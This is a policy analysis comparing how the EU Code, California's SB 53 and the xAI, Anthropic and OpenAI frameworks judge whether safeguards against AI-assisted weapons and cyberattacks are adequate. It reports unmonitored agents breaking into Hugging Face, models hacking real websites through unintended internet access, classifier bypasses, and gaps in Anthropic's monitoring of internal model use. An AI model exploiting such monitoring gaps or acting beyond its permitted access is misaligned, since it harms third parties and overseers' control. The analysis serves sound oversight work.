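The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. Companies can show they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

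Under the Code, a company writes its own criteria for accepting risk. For each systemic risk it defines tiers, usually by what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models haven't reached. It describes the safeguards for each tier and how it will decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must allow a safety margin, and it may not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable. Safeguards must be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks. As in other policies, "sufficiently" sets no specific threshold, but a company can't meet this requirement by testing only non-adversarial questions, as it arguably could under xAI's limit.

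METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how demanding a policy written for the Code could be. Before releasing a model that significantly helps non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, METR's imaginary company must verify that "thousands of hours of red-teaming cannot discover a universal jailbreak". This is an outcome test, and it requires far more testing than the dozens of hours Anthropic expected in 2023. METR doesn't claim that the Code requires this test. The Code doesn't prescribe the tiers or the safeguards, and METR encourages developers to choose their own.

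xAI's 2026 policy borrows the Code's vocabulary and much of its structure, and arrives at an overall judgement instead. The missing tiers may exist in a fuller version, since METR's example has the company publish only summaries where necessary.

The company first judges whether its risks are acceptable, but the European Commission's AI Office can disagree. Signatories send the office their frameworks and a report on each model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No earlier adequacy test gave an outside reviewer these powers.

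The Office can also apply a standard other than the company's own. METR notes that signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. If one company shows that its classifiers withstand thousands of hours of attack, the Office could ask another why its own don't. The Office has had these powers for only a couple of months, so it is uncertain whether it will press companies this hard.

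### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. According to TensorFeed, a website on AI, its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Among other things, they must describe how they:

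- set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and apply safeguards
- review whether the safeguards are adequate before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
- use third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the safeguards

A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

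SB 53 thus requires a review of adequacy but doesn't define adequacy, so it had only a modest effect on xAI's policy. In December 2025, xAI added a sentence promising that reviews before deployment would assess "mitigation effectiveness", but it set no new result that safeguards had to achieve. It also adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which lowered its threshold from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The old and new definitions both also include damage above $1 billion.

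SB 53 does not require an audit either. A company has to describe its approach to using third parties, but it could meet that requirement by saying that it makes little use of them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks.

### Do legal duties reward vague policies?

When a law punishes companies for breaking their own policies, the policy with the least legal risk is one that is hard to break. A company that promises an answer rate below 5% and measures 6% would break such a law. Another company could promise an "acceptable" risk, measure 30%, decide that this is acceptable, and probably still comply, although its model is five times as likely to answer.

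The timing supports this argument only partly. The other three companies had weakened their tests by April 2025, before SB 53 became law. xAI kept its numerical limits in the document where it claimed to comply with SB 53. It removed them six months after the law took effect and about five weeks before the EU could impose fines. Legal caution may explain the removal, but xAI may simply have rewritten its policy to follow the Code.

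The way companies now divide their documents is better evidence that they worry about legal exposure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with "specific regulatory obligations", while the Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic has made a similar separation. A company can then make ambitious promises in one document and legally enforceable ones in another. This may not work as well as the companies hope, because SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that description. OpenAI has already faced a complaint under the law.

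The counter-argument is that disclosure also discourages vagueness. xAI's removal of its only numerical limits looks like a material change, so SB 53 should have required it to publish a justification. The new policy doesn't mention the old limits, though xAI may have explained the change elsewhere. Anthropic, which wants flexible standards, argues that lying about compliance should be an explicit violation of law. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. That is too little to explain a rewrite by itself, and embarrassment and lawsuits probably matter more.

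Disclosure, however, has the same weakness as the duty to comply. A company's claim that it met its 5% limit is false if it exceeded the limit, but a claim that it judged the risk acceptable is false only if it didn't make that judgment. An audit limited to procedure, like the review Anthropic promised in 2024, would have the same problem.

A better audit would test the safeguards' effectiveness against a standard that the company didn't write. The EU comes closer to this than California, because its AI Office can reject a company's judgement that its safeguards are robust enough. The law seems to make precise promises riskier, but companies were abandoning them anyway. Being vague is also much less of an advantage when a regulator can ask for better evidence.

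### The test case under xAI's limit and the EU Code

In the test case, a jailbreak yields usable answers to 7 of 10 weapons questions. That 70% rate is above the 5% maximum xAI set in August 2025, and bans within 48 hours don't lower it. But xAI could release the model without breaking its policy if the limit covered only questions asked without a jailbreak and the model refused nearly all of those.

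The model might pass even if jailbreaks counted. If xAI tried 100 jailbreaks on each question and only this one worked, the average answer rate would be 0.7%. xAI would need to find eight jailbreaks this effective before the average exceeded 5%, although an attacker needs only one. If the model did fail, xAI could still argue that the benefits of releasing it outweighed the risk. Under the 2026 policy, xAI could release the model if the company genuinely found the risk acceptable.

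Under the EU Code, the company would have to apply the criteria it had already written. If it had adopted METR's sample clause, it couldn't release the model unless it disputed that the jailbreak was universal. With criteria as loose as xAI's, it could cite the bans and release the model. The AI Office could then ask how a classifier that let through most of the test questions was sufficiently robust, and whether the bans came soon enough to make up for it. If the company had no good answer, it could be in breach of its EU duties despite following its own policy.

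## February 2026: Anthropic moves adequacy into Risk Reports

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Anthropic had described the old policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable, and had listed seven criteria for judging the deployment safeguards. The new policy drops these criteria. Anthropic now describes the safeguards it plans to maintain and recommends stricter ones for the whole industry. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report in which it estimates the remaining risk and explains whether its models' benefits justify that risk.

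### Why Anthropic stopped promising to act alone

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that society should care about the total risk from all AI developers, which no single company controls. If one company pauses to build better safeguards and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

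Suppose, for illustration, that five companies offer equally capable chatbots, which together create a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, so each company accounts for 0.2 percentage points. If one company withdraws its model and nine in ten of its would-be attackers switch to a competitor, the total falls by only 0.02 points, to 0.98%. The model's absolute risk is roughly 0.2 points, and its marginal risk is 0.02 points. But all five companies can make this calculation, and if they all keep their models available because of it, the risk stays at 1%.

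The second reason is that the capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. In its announcement, Anthropic explains that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe without safeguards. But passing those tests doesn't show that the models are dangerous. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the possibility that a model has crossed one is a weak argument for action. Governments were also slower to act than Anthropic had hoped.

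These reasons explain the changes at higher capability levels better than they explain the loss of the seven criteria. By Anthropic's account, it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, and the old policy pushed it to build better classifiers. It feared that the requirements at later levels, such as keeping out the best state hackers, might be impossible to meet without help. Anthropic could have turned those requirements into recommendations and kept the ASL-3 criteria unchanged. Also, the ambiguity is about whether a model is dangerous, whereas the criteria were about whether its safeguards work.

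Anthropic gives a separate reason for changing the form of its requirements. It found lists of specific controls too rigid for future models, and would rather describe the argument a developer should be able to make. But most of the seven criteria already described such an argument. To its credit, Anthropic rejected the option of keeping the old structure and defining the later levels so loosely that it could easily comply, because it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

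### The plan and the recommendation

Anthropic sets out its plan and its recommendations side by side, for four kinds of dangerous ability. Two rows deal with chemical and biological weapons:

| Threshold | Anthropic's plan for deployment | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons | Classifiers "at least as robust" as the first Constitutional Classifiers, controls on which trusted users can bypass them, red-teaming, rewards for finding jailbreaks, and threat intelligence | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
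| The model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use, plus policy proposals for detecting such threats | The same kind of argument, but covering well-funded and well-staffed attackers |

In the first row, Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation continuously but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. In the second row, it states neither an expectation nor a guarantee.

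The recommended argument for known weapons will "likely require" restrictions on the model, fast detection of misuse, or both, with a strong case that people can't "reliably, sustainably" get around them by jailbreaking. This is looser than the red-teaming criterion that Anthropic dropped. A company could rely on monitoring and bans alone. A jailbreak that works perfectly for three days before it is patched might not count as sustained, even though an attacker could ask many questions in that time.

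Anthropic doesn't define a "strong argument", and admits that developers may have very different ideas of good safeguards. For now, each developer judges its own argument. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are good enough.

Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. It left the row on known weapons unchanged from version 3.1 to 3.4, but changed other rules that affect how people judge the safeguards.

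| Version | Relevant change |
|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2 | Anthropic states that it may pause development or deployment even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2, April 29 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 26 | A new threshold for models that help develop new weapons |
| 3.4, July 8 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted something; the fully unredacted report goes to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

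The new weapons threshold in version 3.3 is the most important of these changes. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crossed the higher weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as an expert team with moderate resources, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under version 3.3, the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for one of the few specialists who could otherwise do the work. The new threshold also covers weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, but it requires much more help from the model.

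According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it harder to deny that its models had crossed the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) called the replacement of scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring other ways a model could help.

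### Can anyone measure the minimum standard?

For known weapons, version 3 is stricter than Anthropic's earlier policies because it is the first to name a safeguard, classifiers, and set a minimum strength for it. If the classifiers became clearly weaker than the first ones, Anthropic could not defend itself by pointing to its bans or refusal training.

In principle, Anthropic could make this comparison by keeping a copy of the old classifiers, having new testers attack both systems on the same model, and measuring how long each one lasts. But the policy leaves some details open, such as whether the "initial" classifiers are the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic or the lighter version that Anthropic deployed in May 2025. The lighter version is more likely, because the policy links to the announcement of its deployment.

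The choice of test attacks also matters. Anthropic trains new classifiers on old jailbreaks, so they should easily beat the 2025 system on those. Attackers have also improved, partly because they now have better AI models to help them. A classifier could match the 2025 system against the attacks of 2025 and still do badly against new ones.

Even a careful comparison may not show which of two safeguards is more robust. Cunningham and colleagues compared two generations of classifiers over hundreds of thousands of attempts. If the two were equally robust and the attempts independent, chance alone would produce a result favouring the newer one at least as strongly about 15% of the time. Anthropic would learn less from a smaller test.

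The minimum also applies to the classifiers' robustness, not to the risk. Suppose the 2025 classifiers let one determined attacker in a hundred through to a model that slightly improved the attacker's chances. If equally robust classifiers guard a later model that improves those chances ten times as much, the risk is ten times as high, but Anthropic still meets its minimum.

Anthropic itself would do the measuring. In each Risk Report, it has to list the safeguards on each model and discuss how well they work, but the policy doesn't require it to compare them with the first classifiers. The yearly third-party review still covers only procedure.

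It is unclear how firmly Anthropic has bound itself. Its statement that it "will" maintain equally or more robust measures sounds like a promise, but the column is headed "our plan as a company", and a footnote describes the column as an overview of commitments made elsewhere. The natural reading is that deploying a clearly weaker classifier would break the policy. Anthropic could dispute this, though doing so would be somewhat embarrassing.

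#### A goal for red-teaming

Some of those other commitments are in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable. They aren't hard commitments, but the company will grade its progress publicly and try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported completing an internal study of how better data retention rules could improve its safeguards.

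One measurable goal is for Anthropic's own red-teaming to find potential jailbreaks better than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic plans to achieve this before its models can automate AI research. A company could meet such a target by running a worse bounty programme, but the target is more informative than a promise to do more red-teaming.

The standard may also be too low. thezvi concluded from the August Risk Report that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than all of Anthropic's other sources, and he doubts that even the institute is close to the limit of what is possible. Anthropic could therefore outperform its bounty hunters and still miss jailbreaks that a small group of specialists would find.

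### What the executives approve

A Risk Report covers every model that Anthropic has released to the public, and some that it uses only internally. The company must include:

- the ways in which the models could cause a catastrophe
- evidence of what the models can do and how they behave
- the safeguards and how effective they are
- the absolute risk that remains from each danger
- whether the models have crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether Anthropic meets the standard it recommends to the industry
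- whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why

Staff write the report, collect criticism from colleagues and usually ask trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any plans that depend on it. The phrase comes from the earlier policy, but under versions 2.0 to 2.2 they decided whether the safeguards met the ASL-3 standard.

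Anthropic doesn't specify what must happen if an excellent assessment concludes that the safeguards are poor. It will explain "whether" the benefits justify the risks, but it sets no rule for cases where they don't. The two executives would presumably stop the release, but Anthropic doesn't tell them how much risk is too much, and they can weigh the risk against benefits that include the company's own contribution to safety research. The determination is therefore delegated to them and rests on a fairly open-ended, holistic judgement.

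The timing is looser as well. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each release. When it deploys a public model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. The rules on approving Risk Reports don't mention these analyses, although the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions. A model only slightly more capable may go without a published assessment until the next report.

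#### When competitors enter the calculation

In 2023, Anthropic refused to excuse its own risks by pointing to other companies' models, but it may now do so under certain conditions. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly because it would add little to that risk, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' abilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and promote regulation.

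If the comparison plays "a major role", the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the executives approve it and the board and the Trust just receive it afterwards. This is the strictest approval rule in any version of Anthropic's policy, and it applies to the argument that most needs scrutiny. However, the policy doesn't specify who decides whether a role is major, so two executives could avoid a vote by calling it minor.

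Anthropic also has to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi saw this candour as the main aim of the Risk Reports.

### What happens when a safeguard fails

Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to restrict deployment if it could not show that its safeguards met the standard. Under version 3, Anthropic will either keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in a Risk Report or "track and report" noteworthy departures, generally in a later Risk Report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

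Suppose Anthropic reports in March that it bans abusive accounts within 48 hours. In April the monitoring team falls behind, and bans start taking two weeks. Anthropic can comply with the policy by disclosing the delay in September. If the delay is temporary, it's unclear whether Anthropic even has to try to limit the added risk.

A jailbreak is an even more awkward case, because the company is still running its classifier exactly as described, but the classifier no longer works. Anthropic would have to discuss this in its next report, which must cover how effective its safeguards are, but it doesn't have to withdraw the model in the meantime. Anthropic no longer promises to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks before they helped an attacker, though its planned safeguards still include continual testing for them.

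Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else with such a model, it will require a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will match or exceed their safety. Neither promise covers a model that helps people make biological weapons but can't automate AI research.

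A third promise could affect an ordinary classifier. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so. Unlike the comparison with the 2025 classifiers, this promise at least raises the standard over time.

After version 3.0 was released, readers pointed out two places where the wording was unclear. Anthropic responded in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, and that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Any company is free to pause, so the clarification does more to reassure critics who thought the policy ruled out a pause than critics who wanted one guaranteed.

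### Eleven months without classifiers

In its first Risk Report, published with version 3.0, Anthropic called the weapons risk from its models very low. In the second, published on August 14, it corrected that rating to low because part of its traffic had been unprotected for eleven months.

The gap was in the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. The classifiers blocked nothing there from their first deployment in May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have let reviewers notice. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admitted that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

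Anthropic searched the old transcripts for misuse. A Claude model checked everything the contractors had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, leaving 62 others. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both good and bad uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most conversations were short.

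That is probably right, but the search was weakest where it mattered most. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and a red-teaming job would have been enough. Such an attacker's questions would have looked like red-teaming. If 35 of those 378 transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 5% chance of missing them all. A company of Anthropic's size could easily have read the other 348.

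Anthropic learned of a second failure from an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of the most capable. For about two weeks, they could use that model without the biological classifiers blocking anything. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. thezvi thinks the contractors probably weren't working on weapons, and would worry more that they were copying the model's abilities.

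Both incidents are failures of coverage. The classifiers may have been as robust as ever, but they weren't running. Even a skilled red team attacking the public website would not have noticed. The wider gap opened under version 2.2, just as Anthropic was concluding that its safeguards met all seven criteria, one of which required it to demonstrate that its controls on trusted users were as good as the classifiers. Anthropic missed the problem under the old test and again in its first Risk Report, where it hadn't considered the contractor platforms at all.

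Anthropic rightly concluded that the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely. It still rated the overall weapons risk as low, which thezvi found reasonable for now. But he pointed out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. Anthropic raised its rating by one step, and readers can't tell what would have led it to raise the rating by two or stop a release.

#### Monitoring the models themselves

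Anthropic also raised its risk rating for misaligned models from very low to low. It relies heavily on automated monitoring of how its staff use Claude, and it disclosed gaps in that monitoring. The monitoring misses some kinds of internal use in ways that a model could in principle predict, and there are simple ways to turn it off. A second filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the cases tested it also discards most of the real alarms. Researchers then read about 50 suspicious records a week.

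A METR staff member who attacked the monitoring found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. thezvi at first found this reassuring, but changed his mind after Claude Opus objected while helping him edit his post. He doesn't explain why. He suggested checking a random sample of everything the models do, so that any activity could be inspected. He was also sceptical that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. In one set of tests, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

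### Who reviews the Risk Reports

Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the overall risk for themselves. A model's ability to help with weapons doesn't trigger this requirement on its own, however heavily Anthropic redacts the report. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also ask for a review. It had not done so for the August report, and thezvi would like it to next time.

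The rules for a review are good when they apply. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on its business. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and can publish their disagreements and their opinion of the redactions. But they can't block a release. They have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic may already have approved its plans by then.

Anthropic has tried the process voluntarily. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated AI research, in which Anthropic assessed the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report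 and promised another review if any changes materially affected METR's opinion.

METR's review didn't cover the weapons safeguards, so METR had no occasion to ask which users the classifiers protected against. An outside reviewer with the same access to the section on those safeguards might have asked in February.

For the August report, Anthropic also had its Mythos 5 model review a draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes, and one of its criticisms was that a section was more reassuring than the evidence justified. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but didn't rewrite the section. A company's own model can't replace an independent reviewer, although this one was more critical than many human reviewers would be.

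### Is disclosure a good replacement?

thezvi was sceptical of Risk Reports at first and has changed his mind. Anthropic revealed several embarrassing failures that it could have kept quiet, and he considers the August report modestly good news, provided the company isn't hiding worse ones. The contractor gap supports him. Under the old policy, Anthropic published a favourable Safeguards Report while the gap existed. Under the new one, it published a correction.

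He is less happy with how companies treat the thresholds. He now takes such policies "seriously" but not "literally". He expects a company to rewrite or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it is technically below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good decisions about releases so far. But the original idea was to agree on the response in advance, and he wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think it shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry will always find reasons to dismiss it.

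Anthropic could have published the same Risk Reports and kept its criteria, including a promise to restrict any model whose safeguards failed a test. Its best reply is that firm promises might force it to stop alone while less careful companies continue. That reply isn't very strong at the level of known weapons, where Anthropic had already met its standard without undue burden.

### The test case under version 3.4

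The test-case model has crossed the threshold for known biological weapons, and a jailbreak gets past its classifier and yields usable answers to 7 of 10 questions. Anthropic could probably release the model without violating version 3.4, unless the jailbreak shows that the classifier is weaker than the 2025 classifiers.

The first Constitutional Classifiers could also be broken, so one jailbreak doesn't prove that Anthropic has fallen below its minimum. The fastest winner of the 2025 public challenge needed an estimated 33 hours. If the testers took about that long, Anthropic could reasonably claim that it still meets its minimum. If they took an afternoon, the claim would look false, and banning accounts within 48 hours wouldn't change that. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish how long the testers took.

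With the jailbreak unpatched, Anthropic would struggle to argue that its safeguards are hard to get round "reliably, sustainably", because a banned attacker can open another account and use the same method. But that standard is a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic would have to discuss in a Risk Report whether it met it, and could admit that it didn't.

Besides calling the residual risk acceptable, Anthropic would have to explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve that explanation, but if it rested mainly on competitors' models being just as easy to jailbreak, the board and the Trust would have to approve it too. Leaving the jailbreak out of the Risk Report would be a clear breach, because Anthropic has to discuss how effective its safeguards are. However, readers might wait up to six months for that report.

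## July 2025 to September 2026: OpenAI applies its standard to released models

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may release a dangerous model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company first had to apply this test to a product in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High in biology. In February 2026, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In September, GPT-6 Astra became its first Critical model, also for cybersecurity.

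OpenAI published dozens of test results to explain the Astra decision. It concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, but didn't specify what refusal rate or jailbreak result would have changed its conclusion.

### "Meaningful friction" for biology

Astra is also High in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats a novice trying to make a known pathogen as the main danger there. OpenAI expects this person to need repeated help, tailored to their problems, at many steps. It therefore worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of safeguards, and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". Anthropic read its own standard similarly in 2025, as requiring safeguards to put "significant obstacles" in an attacker's way.

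The friction comes from several layers:

1. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, including requests disguised as something else.
2. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity. A second, slower model reads these and blocks high-risk answers.
3. For higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers looks for warning signs in the model's internal activity while it writes. They can hold back the answer until a separate check is complete.
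4. Users who keep asking for dangerous help may face stricter blocking, lose access to some abilities or lose their account.

Vetted life-science organisations can get some of the help that OpenAI blocks for everyone else.

In OpenAI's tests, the model without the other layers responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology requests. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped xAI write its test questions, tested Astra with safeguards on and found that the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. The two tests used different questions, and SecureBio has pointed out that answers other than refusals vary a lot in risk. Still, a 17% answer rate is more than three times the limit that xAI had until June 2026. OpenAI has no such limit, so the result couldn't put it in breach of one.

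OpenAI publishes numerical thresholds alongside its test results for dangerous capabilities, but not alongside its refusal and jailbreak results. For example, Astra scored 56% on a test of practical virology. A score above 31% suggests that a model may have High capability, because about four in five expert virologists score below that.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have a fixed minimum for refusals. On September 22, it added two smaller models to the family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both High in biology like Astra. On a set of disguised high-risk biology requests, Astra refused 97.3%, Sol 85.8% and Luna 73.8%, and OpenAI released all three. It tested the models without their classifiers, so the complete systems may be closer together than these figures suggest, but a model's own refusal rate clearly didn't determine whether OpenAI released it.

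### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the safeguards against misalignment, as opposed to misuse, that OpenAI's framework required.

The dispute stems from one row of a table in version 2. For models with High cyber capability, OpenAI lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" as a requirement for "large-scale internal deployment". In the next column, OpenAI warns that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But the warning begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

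| | Strict reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Which models need the safeguards | All models with High cyber capability | Only those that can also act alone for long periods |
| Basis in the text | The requirement doesn't mention autonomy | The description of the danger does |
| Main weakness | The danger described doesn't arise without autonomy | The condition is missing from the list of requirements |

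The strict reading is more natural. OpenAI included other conditions in the list of requirements, such as whether a deployment is internal or external, and could have added autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, it also suggests a misalignment report for any High model that is also autonomous. That suggestion would be partly redundant if the cyber requirement applied only to autonomous models.

The narrow reading, which would clear OpenAI if GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't autonomous enough, has some support in an appendix, where OpenAI accepts "lack of autonomous capability" as one of five arguments that can show a model is safe from misalignment. So even on the strict reading, OpenAI could meet the requirement by showing that the model can't do serious harm on its own.

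The readings therefore differ less in practice than they appear to, mostly in the burden of proof. The strict reading requires OpenAI to produce evidence that the model lacks autonomy and defend it in a Safeguards Report, while the narrow reading requires a report only if OpenAI finds that the model is autonomous. The burden of proof matters because OpenAI classed long-range autonomy as a "research" category, for dangers that it can't yet measure rigorously or that mainly threaten other safeguards.

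The requirement covers large-scale internal use, not public release, so a critic would have to show that OpenAI's own staff used the model widely. That seems likely for a coding model but is hard for outsiders to establish.

In the Astra system card, OpenAI wrote that its framework requires internal safeguards given the model's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". Citing both capabilities fits the narrow reading but doesn't settle the question, because a Critical model needs safeguards during development anyway.

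Since 2026, California's SB 53 has required OpenAI to follow its published framework, so these few words in a badly drafted table could determine whether the company owes a penalty.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

Under Version 2, a model has Critical cyber capability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

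OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and let it work with up to 64 assistant agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a second test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. The experts supervised both tests but gave the model no ideas.

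Other evidence supported a lower rating. The security company Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. And one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems. OpenAI could have used these results to argue that Astra was only High, and it deserves some credit for not doing so.

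The decision took less than four weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls |
| August 18 | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and announced changes to the framework |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
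| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

#### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

The firmest commitment in version 2 was to halt further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra but paused the activities that fell short of the new controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The two-week training pause was for a different reason. OpenAI wanted to secure its training systems after agents running a cyber test with another of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

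OpenAI has two possible defences. The first is that it designated Astra as Critical only on September 1, so the halt may not have applied in August. This defence is weak given the framework's intent, because OpenAI had suspected for more than three weeks that the model was Critical, and the framework calls for extra safeguards even when OpenAI only forecasts that a model will become Critical. The second defence is that OpenAI had already specified the necessary safeguards by writing stricter requirements and letting work continue only where it met them. Version 2 does not require OpenAI to publish the standard or add it to the framework.

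The second defence probably works, but it means that OpenAI wrote the standard while applying it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the first public description of the safeguards a Critical model needs, and also announces that Astra's safeguards are good enough. Outsiders had no earlier standard to compare the model with.

The published finding also doesn't cover development, although version 2 requires sufficient safeguards there too. OpenAI stated that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk "for release". For development, it reported that the large run restarted after new requirements were in place, which implies a similar judgement but doesn't state it.

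### What OpenAI required during development

OpenAI considers two ways a model like Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious user could direct it to attack something, or it could attack without being asked. The second can happen before any customer has access, as the Hugging Face incident had just shown.

OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training and testing in which models could use tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. It later tested its safeguards for released products against the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. If so, OpenAI had effective safeguards but wasn't using them where they were needed, much as Anthropic had left its contractors' platforms without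 classifiers.

The High standard may not have required anything better. Version 2 requires misalignment safeguards before "large-scale internal deployment", and a test run may not count as a deployment. For Astra, OpenAI closed this gap by extending monitoring to every use of the model with tools, including training and testing.

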